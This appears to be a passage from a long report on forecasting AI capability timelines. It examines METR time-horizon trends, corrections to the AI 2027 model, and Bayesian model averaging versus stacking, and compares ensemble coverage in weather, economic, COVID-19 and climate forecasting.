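AI Futures Project has a good answer to the nanosecond example. If doublings become easier as AI becomes more capable, the doubling time depends on the AI's ability rather than the date. Anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should therefore lengthen the first doubling. With α = 0.1, starting at 7.5 minutes instead of 15 means a first doubling of 5 months, and the curve reaches infinity after 50 months instead of 45. Starting at 15 nanoseconds delays that point by about 160 years.

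This makes the curve more sensible, but once the doubling time has become very short, it still hardly matters to the forecast whether a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of months or decades.

Another part of the dispute concerned a programming error. The model assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. titotal ran this assumption backwards and found it implied that research in 2022 had gone at only about 0.6 times its speed without AI. Lifland had meant the calculation to work on the gain from AI, so that the speed multiplier could never fall below 1. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the published code multiplied research speed by about 3.1 instead of the intended 1.9. Fixing this error alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months.

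Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the group made the corrections prompted by two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, and a few smaller ones of its own. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. These changes came from fixing the model, not from new measurements of AI, so an interval calculated with the original code could not have accounted for them.

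A mid-2025 update added uncertainty about α and often delayed the start of the acceleration. titotal saw no justification for the delay, though it fits Lifland's view that planning skills matter most for long tasks. For the next model, the group kept the same type of curve but lowered the central α to 8%. By then, it put the current doubling time at 5.5 to 6 months. Together, these seemingly small changes would postpone the point at which the curve reaches infinity from 45 months to about 72.

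That comparison assumes steady growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The group's curve depends on effective compute rather than the date, so slower growth in computing power would further delay the point where the curve reaches infinity. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model did. The group attributes much of the change to lower expectations of how far AI will speed up research before coding is fully automated.

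The newer model is still very sensitive to the shape of the curve. Of its 33 parameters, the one that controls superexponential growth can by itself shift the model's date for automated coding by two decades. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine this parameter precisely.

Kwa's alternative model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It uses the growth of effective compute to estimate how much of AI research AI can do, and Kwa deliberately excluded superexponential growth in capability. The model's median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. Kwa thinks any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it.

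Kwa's model leaves out time horizons, which avoids the dispute about their growth, but it still has to assume a curve. Kwa assumes that the automated share of research follows an S-curve because that is the simplest option. He describes his parameter ranges as educated guesses. He would like to backtest the model on data from before 2026, but considers this probably infeasible. AI did so little of the research before 2025 that the main effect in the model had barely begun.

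## Does weighting models by past fit make the confidence level sounder?

A forecaster who can't tell which growth curve is right can keep several and average their forecasts. If *Fₖ*(*t*) is the probability of reaching a milestone by date *t* under model *k*, this ensemble gives

$$F(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k F_k(t),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k=1.$$

The stated interval comes from the quantiles of *F*, so its confidence level depends on the weights *wₖ* as well as on the models. The four curves in the reanalysis of METR's results fit past data almost equally well but lead to dates years apart. If the forecaster gives more weight to models that fit better, as seems natural, the confidence level therefore depends heavily on the rule for turning small differences in fit into weights.

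### From fit to weights

The simplest choice ignores fit and gives each of *K* models a weight of 1/*K*. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) instead weights each model by the probability that it is true, given the data *y*:

$$w_k=\frac{p(y\mid M_k)\,p(M_k)}{\sum_j p(y\mid M_j)\,p(M_j)},\qquad p(y\mid M_k)=\int p(y\mid\theta,M_k)\,p(\theta\mid M_k)\,d\theta$$

Here *p*(*Mₖ*) is the model's prior probability and θ stands for its parameters. The integral, called the marginal likelihood, is the average probability of the data over the parameter values the prior allows. A vague prior allows many values that fit the data badly, which lowers the average.

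Bayesian model averaging is sensitive to choices that hardly affect the forecast. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1. Normal priors with a scale of 10, 100 or 1,000 are all practically flat over that range. Yet raising the scale from 10 to 100 divides the model's probability by roughly 10, and raising it from 10 to 1,000 divides it by roughly 100.

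Cross-validation depends much less on the prior. In its leave-one-out form, the forecaster removes one observation, fits the model to the rest and takes the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the missing value. Adding up these log scores over all the observations gives a total *Lₖ*, which a simple formula converts to a weight:

$$L_k=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k),\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{L_k}}{\sum_j e^{L_j}}$$

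Each point of difference in score between two models multiplies the ratio of their weights by about 2.7. Yao and colleagues call this method pseudo-BMA. They also test pseudo-BMA+, a version that allows for chance in the scores. It recalculates the weights many times, randomly varying how much each observation counts, and averages the results. This moves the weights away from 0 and 1.

Stacking chooses all the weights together, to make the mixture as good as possible at predicting the left-out observations:

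$$\max_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)$$

Stacking weights each model by what it adds to the others. A model with a poor total score can still get a large weight if it does well on the observations that the leading model predicts badly. The weights therefore aren't probabilities that the models are true.

### When none of the candidates is true

If one of the candidate models generated the data, its weight under Bayesian model averaging (BMA) approaches 1 as the data accumulate. BMA is then also the best possible method on average over the priors, though it can still do badly for particular parameter values. Yao and colleagues simulated a choice among 15 regressions, the largest of which was the true model. With up to 200 observations, the priors on the parameters made BMA predict worse than nearly all the other methods.

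Nobody thinks that AI progress exactly follows a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve. Even when every candidate is wrong, BMA eventually gives all the weight to the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average log score that a forecaster loses by using the candidate instead of the true distribution. Pseudo-BMA tends to do the same. Stacking converges to the mixture with the best expected log score, and equal weights don't change.

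Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models have the same standard deviation, but their means are the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The candidate at 3 is closest, and its expected lead over the one at 4 is 0.1 points per observation. After 60 observations, the expected lead is six points, which corresponds to odds of 400 to 1 in favor of a model that is wrong. Stacking gives roughly 60% of the weight to the candidate at 3 and 40% to the one at 4. This mixture is also wrong, but it predicts better than either candidate alone.

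A Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weight near 1 means only that a model outperforms the other candidates on data like those already observed. The curve closest to the truth for 2019–2026 may not be the closest for 2030. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023), an overview of the field, reports that stacking can be more robust than BMA when no candidate is true, possibly because it uses cross-validation. That advantage is also limited to new data that resemble the data already observed.

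### A mixture of two dates

Suppose model A predicts a milestone in 2028 with a standard deviation of one year, and model B predicts it in 2038 with a standard deviation of three years. The table shows how the combined forecast changes as A's weight increases.

| Weights (A, B) | A's lead in log score | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 2027.2 | 2030.5 | 2040.5 |
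| 0.85, 0.15 | 1.7 | 2026.8 | 2028.2 | 2036.7 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 2.2 | 2026.8 | 2028.1 | 2031.1 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 2.9 | 2026.7 | 2028.1 | 2029.6 |

At equal weights, the median is 2030.5, which falls in a gap between the two models' forecasts. The chance that the milestone arrives between 2030 and 2031 is only about 1.4%, so the median is a poor guess at the actual date.

The upper end of the interval is very sensitive to the weights. A lead of 2.2 points moves the 90% quantile from 2040.5 to about 2031. The 95% quantile is still 2038, because half of B's 10% weight lies beyond that date. Widening the prior on one of B's parameters by a factor of ten would lower B's score by about 2.3 points under BMA, enough to cause the whole shift without any new data.

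With equal weights on models A and B, the 80% interval runs from 2027.2 to 2040.5 and contains the outcome about 80% of the time whichever model is right. With weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, the interval runs from 2026.8 to 2031.1 and contains the outcome 89% of the time if A is right, but about 1% of the time if B is. The narrower interval is an improvement only if the evidence for A justifies odds of nine to one.

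### Odds computed from AI results

The best and worst curves in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* differ by six points, which pseudo-BMA would turn into odds of about 400 to 1. With the older AI models included, the difference is three points, which would still mean odds of 20 to 1.

How much a difference means depends on its standard error. If *dᵢ* is the difference between two models' log scores on observation *i*, the usual estimate is

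$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{n\,\text{Var}(d_i)}.$$

*Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) works through an example in which two models' scores differ by 10.2 points, with a standard error of 5.1. Ignoring the standard error, that difference gives odds of about 27,000 to 1. Averaging the weights over a normal error with that standard error, much as pseudo-BMA+ does, reduces the odds to about 30 to 1. The whole difference came from one model's poor predictions for 10 to 15 people.

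If the six-point difference between the AI curves has a standard error of six points, the same averaging gives the leading curve a weight of about 83%, or odds of 5 to 1 instead of 400 to 1. In the example with models A and B, a six-point lead for A would put the 90% quantile at 2029.3 under pseudo-BMA and at 2037.3 after this correction.

The standard error itself is often too small. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020), Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues simulated thousands of datasets with 16 to 1,024 observations and compared pairs of regression models, one of which added a term to the other. The usual methods could badly misstate the uncertainty when the models made similar predictions, outliers violated the models' assumptions, or there were few observations. When the added term had no real effect, the estimated difference between the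 models was negatively correlated with the true difference.

In the AI comparison, the curves make similar predictions, there are few leading models, and the straight line is a special case of the quadratic. Sivula and colleagues note that when two statistical models make similar predictions, choosing the wrong one reduces accuracy only slightly. This holds for new observations that resemble the old ones, but not for growth curves that agree on the past and give forecasts years apart.

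Stacking responds less strongly to small differences in fit. In a comment on the reanalysis, Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, used it to compare a single straight line with two lines that meet at a bend. The bent trend, which became much steeper in early 2024, got 64% of the weight. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win" because the two trends fit almost equally well.

### Errors in minutes or in doublings

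The choice of error scale can matter even more than the standard error. Ge and colleagues don't turn the mean squared errors of their sigmoid (27.37) and METR's exponential (339.93) on 15 leading models into odds, but a forecaster weighting by fit would. If errors are normal and equally large for all the models, and each curve has its own estimated error size, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{339.93}{27.37}\right)^{15/2}\approx 1.6\times10^{8}.$$

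The sigmoid has an extra parameter, but even after a standard small-sample penalty for it, the odds in its favour exceed 20 million to one.

These odds assume that errors are equally large in minutes for every model. The sigmoid's typical error is about five minutes, so the calculation treats GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes as accurate to about 4%. But METR (2026) describes intervals that have usually extended a factor of two each way, and sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best. A 20% miss on GPT-5 alone would add 50 to a curve's mean squared error, nearly twice the sigmoid's total. The odds therefore depend mainly on the newest models, as did the shape of the fitted sigmoid.

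A logarithmic scale suits errors that multiply. Six of the 15 models (GPT-2, GPT-3.5, o1, o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5) are enough for a rough check. A straight line through the logarithms of their time horizons has a typical error of 0.6 doublings. The sigmoid used here has the published midpoint, a ceiling of about 200 minutes, and a growth rate set so that the curve passes through o1. It gives GPT-3.5 a time horizon of 1.3 seconds instead of 36. For GPT-2, it gives 0.2 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds, which is too low by more than 13 doublings.

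A fair comparison would refit the sigmoid on the logarithmic scale too. The logarithm of a sigmoid can only bend downwards, while these six points bend upwards overall, so the best-fitting sigmoid has a ceiling so high that it is practically a straight line on that scale. Refitting turns odds of more than 100 million to one into roughly even odds, which slightly favour the exponential because the sigmoid is penalised for its extra parameter.

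### Filling gaps and forecasting ahead

Another weakness of leave-one-out scores for long-range forecasts is that they measure interpolation. When a model from mid-2024 is left out, the method predicts it using models from before and after it. Two curves can do this equally well and still give very different forecasts for 2030.

*Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) demonstrates the problem with a simulated series in which 90% of each value's deviation from the mean carries over to the next and new shocks have a variance of 1. A leave-one-out score measures only how well a model predicts a missing value when the values on both sides are known, and the error in that prediction has a variance of about 0.55. Forecasting beyond the end of the series is harder, with an error variance of about 1 at one step ahead and 4.6 at ten steps.

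Leave-future-out validation fits each model to the first *i* observations, scores its forecast of the next *M*, then moves forward and repeats this:

$$L_k^{\text{future}}=\sum_{i=L}^{N-M}\log p(y_{i+1},\dots,y_{i+M}\mid y_1,\dots,y_i,M_k)$$

*L* is the smallest number of observations that the forecaster considers enough for a first fit. *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2019) compares the two methods on 98 annual water levels of Lake Huron. The score was −88.9 for leave-one-out and −93.5 for forecasting one year ahead. In the paper's simulations, leave-one-out was too optimistic for every kind of series except a constant one, especially for series with a trend.

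Part of this optimism cancels out when a forecaster compares two models, because the later data improve the fit of both. It may not cancel out for growth curves, because later observations can help fit a flexible curve's bend in the right place, and those observations aren't available when the curve is used to forecast.

BMA already includes a form of leave-future-out validation. A curve's log marginal likelihood is the sum of its log scores for predicting each observation from the earlier ones, with the first prediction made from the prior alone. This is why the prior matters so much. It also means that BMA scores curves only on forecasts one observation ahead. The AI models in Ge and colleagues' dataset came out about two months apart from May 2024 to November 2025. A curve can predict well two months ahead and still be badly wrong four years ahead.

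A forecaster can set *M* to cover a longer distance, but METR's record then allows very few tests. Only five of the 15 models came out before 2024. The forecaster would have to fit a curve with two to four parameters to those five, and by the end of 2025 would have only one two-year forecast to score. The ten later models aren't ten independent tests of that forecast, because most of them benefited from the same change, the introduction of reasoning training in September 2024. Leave-future-out validation measures the right thing, but one outcome is far too little to set precise weights.

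### Curves that reach infinity or level off

Some curves affect the ensemble in a way that hardly depends on the milestone. Suppose that a curve has weight *w* and becomes infinite by date *t\**. It has then passed every finite threshold by that date, so *Fₖ*(*t\**) is 1 and

$$F(t^*)\ge w.$$

The other models can only add to this. If the date of infinity is uncertain, the lower limit is *w* times the probability that the date is no later than *t\**.

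The coding forecast behind *AI 2027* gave a weight of nearly one half to a curve on which time horizons become infinite at a finite date. With the forecast's central parameter values, this happens after 45 months, so nearly half the probability falls within 45 months whether the target is one month of work or a thousand years. Past fit does little to constrain this share, because METR's data fit this curve and an exponential almost equally well and contain almost no information about when time horizons would become infinite.

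An S-curve has the opposite effect. If its ceiling is below the threshold and its weight is *v*, the probability of never reaching the threshold is at least *v*, so quantiles above 1 − *v* have no date. With equal weights on the four curves in the reanalysis, the probability of never reaching 125-year tasks is almost a quarter, and the 90% quantile has no date. Without the S-curve, equal weights on the other three curves put the 90% quantile at roughly the end of 2032.

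### What goes on the list

Even with equal weights, the forecast depends on how the forecaster counts models. In the example with A and B, adding a near-copy of A as a third model moves the median from 2030.5 to 2028.7, while adding a near-copy of B instead moves it to 2036. In the reanalysis, the quadratic and the power law are similarly close to each other because both accelerate, so equal weights on the three curves without a ceiling give accelerating curves two thirds of the total weight.

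In the reanalyst's example of a list that reflects a belief, someone who expects acceleration gives each of these two curves half the weight. The average forecast is then that AI will reach an 80% success rate on 125-year tasks in about April 2031. Adding the straight line and giving each curve a third of the weight moves the average to mid-2032.

BMA and pseudo-BMA have the same problem with duplicates. When Yao and colleagues added copies of the candidate at 4 to their example with 15 observations, its combined weight rose and the forecasts got worse. Stacking's forecasts did not change, because a copy makes no new mixtures possible. Priors that divide one model's weight among its near-copies can help BMA. No method can give weight to a curve that nobody listed, such as the trend with a bend, which the reanalysis leaves out.

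Yao and colleagues found that stacking is unstable in very small samples, and that its leave-one-out estimates are poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. By that rule, fifteen AI models would support only three parameters, but the S-curve in the reanalysis has four. Testing many curves adds to the problem, because the best score among them is partly luck.

The strongest argument for weighting by fit is that some curves are incompatible with the data. Suppose someone adds a curve on which time horizons grow by the same number of minutes every year. A straight line from GPT-2 to GPT-5 would put GPT-4 at about 86 minutes, but METR measured only a few. The error is about four doublings, or eight standard deviations if a typical measurement is accurate to within a factor of two. GPT-4 alone would lower the curve's score by about 32 points.

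This curve gains about 21 minutes a year, so it would take more than 450 years to reach a month of work. If the three models were weighted equally, it would put a third of the probability centuries away. Any sensible weighting by fit removes it, and no plausible correction to the standard error would bring it back. But the four curves in the reanalysis differ in fit by only three to six points, which is too little to rule any of them out. A forecaster who needs to weight them has to rely on arguments about what drives AI progress.

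## Have weighted ensembles kept their stated coverage in other fields?

Ensembles in other fields have a mixed record of keeping their stated coverage. Forecasters of weather, the economy, epidemics and the climate also combine models that disagree, and except in climate projection they soon learn what happened. Weather forecasters can correct an ensemble until its intervals contain almost exactly the stated share of outcomes. Intervals for COVID-19 cases contained far less than the stated share when cases were rising fast. In real-time tests, the case forecasts got worse when forecasters gave more weight to the models with the best recent scores.

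### Weather: a correction after every forecast

A weather ensemble often consists of many runs of a single model, and the 5% and 95% quantiles of the runs give a 90% interval. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) tested three such ensembles, GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS, by comparing their forecasts of temperature and precipitation across the globe with what happened in 2022–2024. Most of the raw intervals were too narrow, even though forecasters often consider these models well calibrated.

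The correction adds a margin *c* to both ends of the interval and updates it once the outcome is known. In its simplest form, the rule for a 90% interval is

$$c_{\text{new}} = c_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\text{miss} - 0.1),$$

where *miss* is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and η sets the speed of adjustment. A miss raises the margin by 0.9η and a hit lowers it by 0.1η, so the margin settles only when there are nine hits for every miss. Adding up the updates over *T* forecasts gives

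$$\text{miss rate} = 0.1 + \frac{c_{\text{end}} - c_{\text{start}}}{\eta T}.$$

As long as the margin stays within some limit, the last term shrinks towards zero. This version keeps adjusting when the weather or the model's skill changes, so unlike simpler conformal intervals, it doesn't need future errors to be exchangeable with past ones.

Coverage came within one percentage point of the target in a few days and within a tenth of a point after about a month. These must be averages over many places, since coverage at one location over a month of daily forecasts can only change in steps of about three points. The correction worked for forecasts 1 to 15 days ahead and hardly changed a standard score that also penalises needlessly wide intervals.

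The guarantee applies only to average coverage over the long run. On days hotter or wetter than the local 95% quantile for the date, the raw intervals had worse coverage than usual. The correction improved coverage for extreme temperatures, but it remained below the stated level. The correction made little difference for extreme precipitation.

The method also depends on quick feedback. A five-day forecast yields its first correction after five days, and a four-year forecast after four years. Someone who made a four-year AI forecast every year would need 13 years to see ten outcomes, the fewest that can show a hit rate of exactly 90%.

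### Economics: what it costs to estimate weights

Asch and colleagues corrected the width of an interval without weighting competing models. Weigel's *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* reports a test of weighting with two seasonal forecasting systems and about 40 years of summer temperatures. Weighting the systems equally beat using either one alone, and weights fitted to all 40 years did even better. But weights fitted to less than 20 years did worse than equal weights.

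Weigel explains that combining models helps mostly because single models are overconfident. If each model gives a narrow interval around a different wrong value, pooling them widens the interval and cancels some of the errors. The gain is small if the models are already well calibrated, and it largely disappears if they share the same error.

Economists have long found that simple averages of forecasts are hard to improve on. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes the "forecast combination puzzle", in which weights estimated to be optimal often give larger squared errors than equal weights. The usual explanation is that estimating the weights introduces additional error.

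A rough calculation shows how large this cost is. Suppose a forecaster combines *K* unbiased forecasts and estimates the weights by regression from *n* independent past outcomes. The weights must add up to 1, so *K* − 1 of them are free, and each adds about 1/*n* of the lowest achievable mean squared error (MSE). Estimated weights therefore beat equal ones only if

$$n > (K-1)\,\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{best}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{equal}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{best}}}.$$

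If two models have independent errors and one has twice the error variance of the other, the better model should get two thirds of the weight. This lowers the mean squared error by 11% compared with equal weights, and about eight outcomes are enough to make estimating the weights worthwhile. If the worse model's variance is only 20% larger, equal weights are almost optimal and the forecaster needs about 120 outcomes.

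Bad weights increase the error more than good weights reduce it. In the first example, giving two thirds of the weight to the wrong model raises the error by 33%. Weigel describes the same imbalance in a simple simulation of climate projections, where bad weights could lose more information than the best weights gained.

The calculation assumes that the models' relative skill stays the same. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists changes in the underlying process as another reason estimated weights are unstable. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, the possible gain from estimating weights instead of using equal ones is often too small to make up for estimation error.

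*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a different explanation: errors from fitting the individual models can obscure even large differences due to the weights, so the usual tests may miss a real improvement. This weakens the case that estimated weights are useless, but a forecaster with a short record still can't tell whether they helped. Much of the economic evidence concerns the accuracy of single-number forecasts, so it doesn't show whether weighted intervals keep their stated coverage.

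### COVID-19: many outcomes, few turning points

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) based its official forecasts on the Hub's ensemble. The teams forecast deaths and cases one to four weeks ahead as sets of quantiles. For most of the period, the official ensemble took the median of the teams' values at each quantile and gave every team equal weight.

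In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) compared this with trained ensembles, which combined forecasts from the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave the best of them more weight. The score penalised wide intervals and outcomes that fell outside them. The researchers fixed their methods on 3 May 2021 and then tested them on new forecasts until March 2022.

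| Test | Trained ensemble on deaths | Trained ensemble on cases |
|---|---|---|
| US, while developing the methods | Better than equal weights | Better than equal weights |
| US, after fixing the methods | Better | Worse |
| Europe, after fixing the methods | Worse | Worse |

In the first test, weighting by past skill looked good for both deaths and cases, but the researchers were still using those results to choose among methods. If they had stopped after that test, they would have recommended it for cases too.

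The trained ensemble failed on cases because the best team kept changing. In July 2021, only one team predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. The ensemble began to give it more weight, but the team went on predicting growth as the wave faded and within weeks had the worst score. Much the same happened with another team during the Omicron wave. Ray and colleagues also calculated, in hindsight, which weights would have been best each week, and found that one week's best weights did little to predict the next week's.

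Deaths were easier to forecast because reported cases rise and fall before deaths do. Models that used case numbers could predict a turn in deaths, and a few teams did this consistently well. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks and found the equally weighted ensemble more consistently accurate than the stand-alone models. In Europe, about half the teams covered only a few countries, so choosing the top ten left the trained ensemble with very few models in many countries.

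Ray and colleagues later found that limiting any one team to 20% or 30% of the weight would have greatly improved the case forecasts, mostly near the peaks. The Hub adopted a 30% limit in January 2022. The researchers warn that they chose the limit in hindsight, and tighter limits slightly lowered the coverage of 95% intervals.

Forecasts of COVID-19 cases had poor coverage. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, examined 9.7 million forecasts. The 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's 95% intervals for one week ahead contained fewer than half. Over the whole period, no team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes.

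Coverage was also lower four weeks ahead than one week ahead. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that the ensemble's coverage was clearly too low for cases two or more weeks ahead, but satisfactory for deaths. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places for forecasts made one, two, three and four weeks ahead.

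The US trained ensemble did no better on cases than the simple median, but one team had some success with weighting. It combined three machine-learning models and weighted them by hand each week based on their performance the week before. Its 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at the national, state and county levels. But the team stopped forecasting in June 2021, so its intervals were not tested on the Delta or Omicron wave.

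Wide intervals can also contain the outcome at a turning point. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* found that the forecasts tended to overshoot peaks, but in its examples of four-week forecasts the observed peaks still fell inside the intervals.

The 9.7 million forecasts provide far fewer than 9.7 million independent tests, because they cover about 70 weeks and states and counties went through the same few waves. Forecasters had plenty of data on ordinary weeks but saw only a handful of turning points.

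Coverage also depends on how the forecasts are combined. The Hub combined the models' quantiles, which gives intervals about as wide as a typical model's, even when the models disagree. Ray and colleagues note that a mixture of the models' distributions would widen when they disagree, but extreme forecasts would affect it more. In the earlier example of an AI milestone that model A predicts for 2028 and model B for 2038, the equal mixture had an 80% interval from 2027.2 to 2040.5. Averaging the quantiles instead gives 2030.4 to 2035.6, which would contain the outcome less than 1% of the time if A is right and about 20% of the time if B is right.

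### Climate: projections that nobody can check yet

Climate projections reach decades ahead, so modellers don't have a long series of outcomes from which to learn how to weight their models. They can compare models with past observations, but they used many of those observations to build and adjust the models. *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (2010) raises this concern and finds little agreement on how to tell good models from bad ones.

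Even a fair test on the past might not identify the best model for the future. Weigel pointed out that approximations that work in today's climate may fail in a warmer one, and that processes too weak to matter now may become important. He cited many studies that found only a weak relation between how well a model reproduces the present climate and what it projects. He concluded in 2011 that equal weights were often the safer choice unless there was a clear link between what modellers observe and what they want to predict.

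Equal weights are hard to achieve, however, because many climate models share code, data and basic assumptions. Weigel shows a cluster analysis in which models from the same institution, or with versions of the same atmospheric model, mostly grouped together. If every model gets the same weight, an institution that submits four versions gets four times the weight of an institution that submits one. Shared errors don't average out, so 20 models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduce the error variance only about as much as two independent models would.

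The spread of the models is not a probability distribution, because nobody drew them at random from all the plausible ways to model the climate. The collection depends on which centres had the budget and interest to take part, and Weigel calls it an "ensemble of opportunity". Adding or removing a few models can change the range considerably.

A forecaster has to assume how the models relate to the real climate to get a probability from their spread. One option is to assume that each model equals the truth plus an independent error. With 20 models and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C between them, the 90% interval is then the average plus or minus about 0.2 °C, and adding models narrows it further. The other is to assume that the real climate is exchangeable with the models, like one more draw from the same group. The interval is then plus or minus about 0.8 °C, however many models there are.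 Both intervals come from the same model results, and there are too few outcomes to settle which assumption is better.

Knutti (2017) proposes a weighting scheme in which a climate model loses weight if it matches observations poorly or closely resembles other models. For Arctic sea ice, some models are so far from observations that weighting all of them equally makes little sense. Because the real outcomes aren't yet known, the scheme uses a "perfect model" test, which treats one model's simulation as reality and uses the other models to predict its future from its past. This test can't reveal an error that all the models share, because the simulation treated as reality has the same error.

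### How the IPCC lowered a confidence level

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, allowed for such unmeasured errors by lowering the stated probability. Its Fifth Assessment Report in 2013 used the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles of the models' projected warming, which is a 90% interval if read literally. The IPCC called this range only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%, to account for uncertainties that the models did not capture. For the highest-emission scenario, the range was 2.6 to 4.8 °C of warming by 2081–2100, compared with 1986–2005.

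If errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations on each side of the mean, and a 66% interval extends 0.95. Relabelling the 90% range as a 66% range therefore allows for true uncertainty up to about 1.7 times as large as the spread of the models. The IPCC chose the new level by expert judgement. It had no record of past century-long projections from which to calculate how often such ranges fail.

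For its global temperature projections, the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) combined climate models with observed warming and a separate assessment of climate sensitivity, no longer relying on the raw model range. Some of the newest models projected more than 5 °C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which was improbable given other evidence, and counting all the models equally would have raised the projections. The sensitivity assessment drew on physical processes, temperature records and ancient climates.

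With this extra evidence, the IPCC projected warming of 3.3 to 5.7 °C above 1850–1900 for a similar high-emission scenario and called that range "very likely", meaning a probability of at least 90%. The range is only slightly wider than the one from 2013 but has a much higher stated probability. The outcome won't be known for decades, so the higher probability rests on the physical link between past and future warming, the kind of link Weigel had asked for.

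### What a short AI record can support

Weights based on past fit worked where forecasters had many outcomes, a stable process and a known link between past and future skill. The AI record has far too few outcomes. Weighting four growth curves requires estimating three free weights. If equal weights gave a mean squared error 10% above the best possible, the forecaster would need about 30 independent outcomes at the relevant forecast distance before estimated weights did better. METR's record can provide at most one for a forecast four or five years ahead.

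The growth of AI time horizons has not been stable either. It appears to have sped up in 2024, and the curves that best match the speed-up now get more weight. Those curves may be right, but in the COVID-19 ensemble the same rule gave more weight to the team that had predicted the Delta wave's growth, shortly before the wave faded.

Past skill is of some use in judging AI forecasts. A curve that misses today's time horizons by several doublings is a poor basis for a forecast, as is a climate model with far too much Arctic sea ice. To distinguish among curves that match the present, forecasters would need an early sign of a change in pace, as case numbers were for deaths. Training compute might provide one, but public estimates of it exist for too few of the systems METR has measured.

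## How have stated forecasts of AI progress fared so far?

The forecasts of AI progress that can now be checked include both overestimates and underestimates. Most looked only a year or two ahead and few gave an interval, so they are an indirect test of the confidence levels that forecasters attach to dates in the 2030s.

### METR's trend, one year on

In a 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated that time horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes on METR's January 2026 task suite. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. At 207 days per doubling, its time horizon would have been about 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, nearly two doublings more.

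Even the fast end of the interval, 166 days, gives only 4.2 hours, below METR's range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. But that interval covers only the error in the slope, so it was too narrow for a forecast. How far the forecast missed also depends on the starting model and on which trend the forecaster extends.

| Starting model | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | Doublings below 12 hours |
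|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) | 207 days | 3.2 hours | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) | 143 days | 5.4 hours | 1.2 |
| o3 (121 minutes) | 207 days | 5.4 hours | 1.1 |
| o3 (121 minutes) | 143 days | 8.4 hours | 0.5 |

Kwa and colleagues estimated the 143-day figure from 2024 models alone. OpenAI's o3, the newest model in the paper, was well above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), which they took as a possible sign of faster growth. However, they had little confidence in a trend for 2024–2025 because it rested on only seven leading models. The faster trend has been more accurate than the long-run trend so far.

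The change of task suite explains part of the miss. If one doubling on the old suite corresponds to 1.2 doublings on the new one, as Costa estimated, the 207-day trend becomes a 172-day trend and the forecast rises to about 4 hours. Measurement error could explain more. METR's lowest combined estimate for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 9 minutes, which is 0.7 doublings above the original forecast instead of 1.9. Growth was therefore probably faster than the trend, but how much faster is unknown.

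Such an error is fairly ordinary under Farmer and Lafond's formula. With a trend estimated from six yearly changes and a volatility *K* of one doubling a year, the 90% interval for 346 days ahead extends 2.1 doublings each way, enough to include the result. But the rough estimate that supported this value of *K* used Opus 4.6 itself. Without that model, the same calculation gives a *K* of about 0.7, and the interval extends only 1.5 doublings each way, which is too narrow to include the result.

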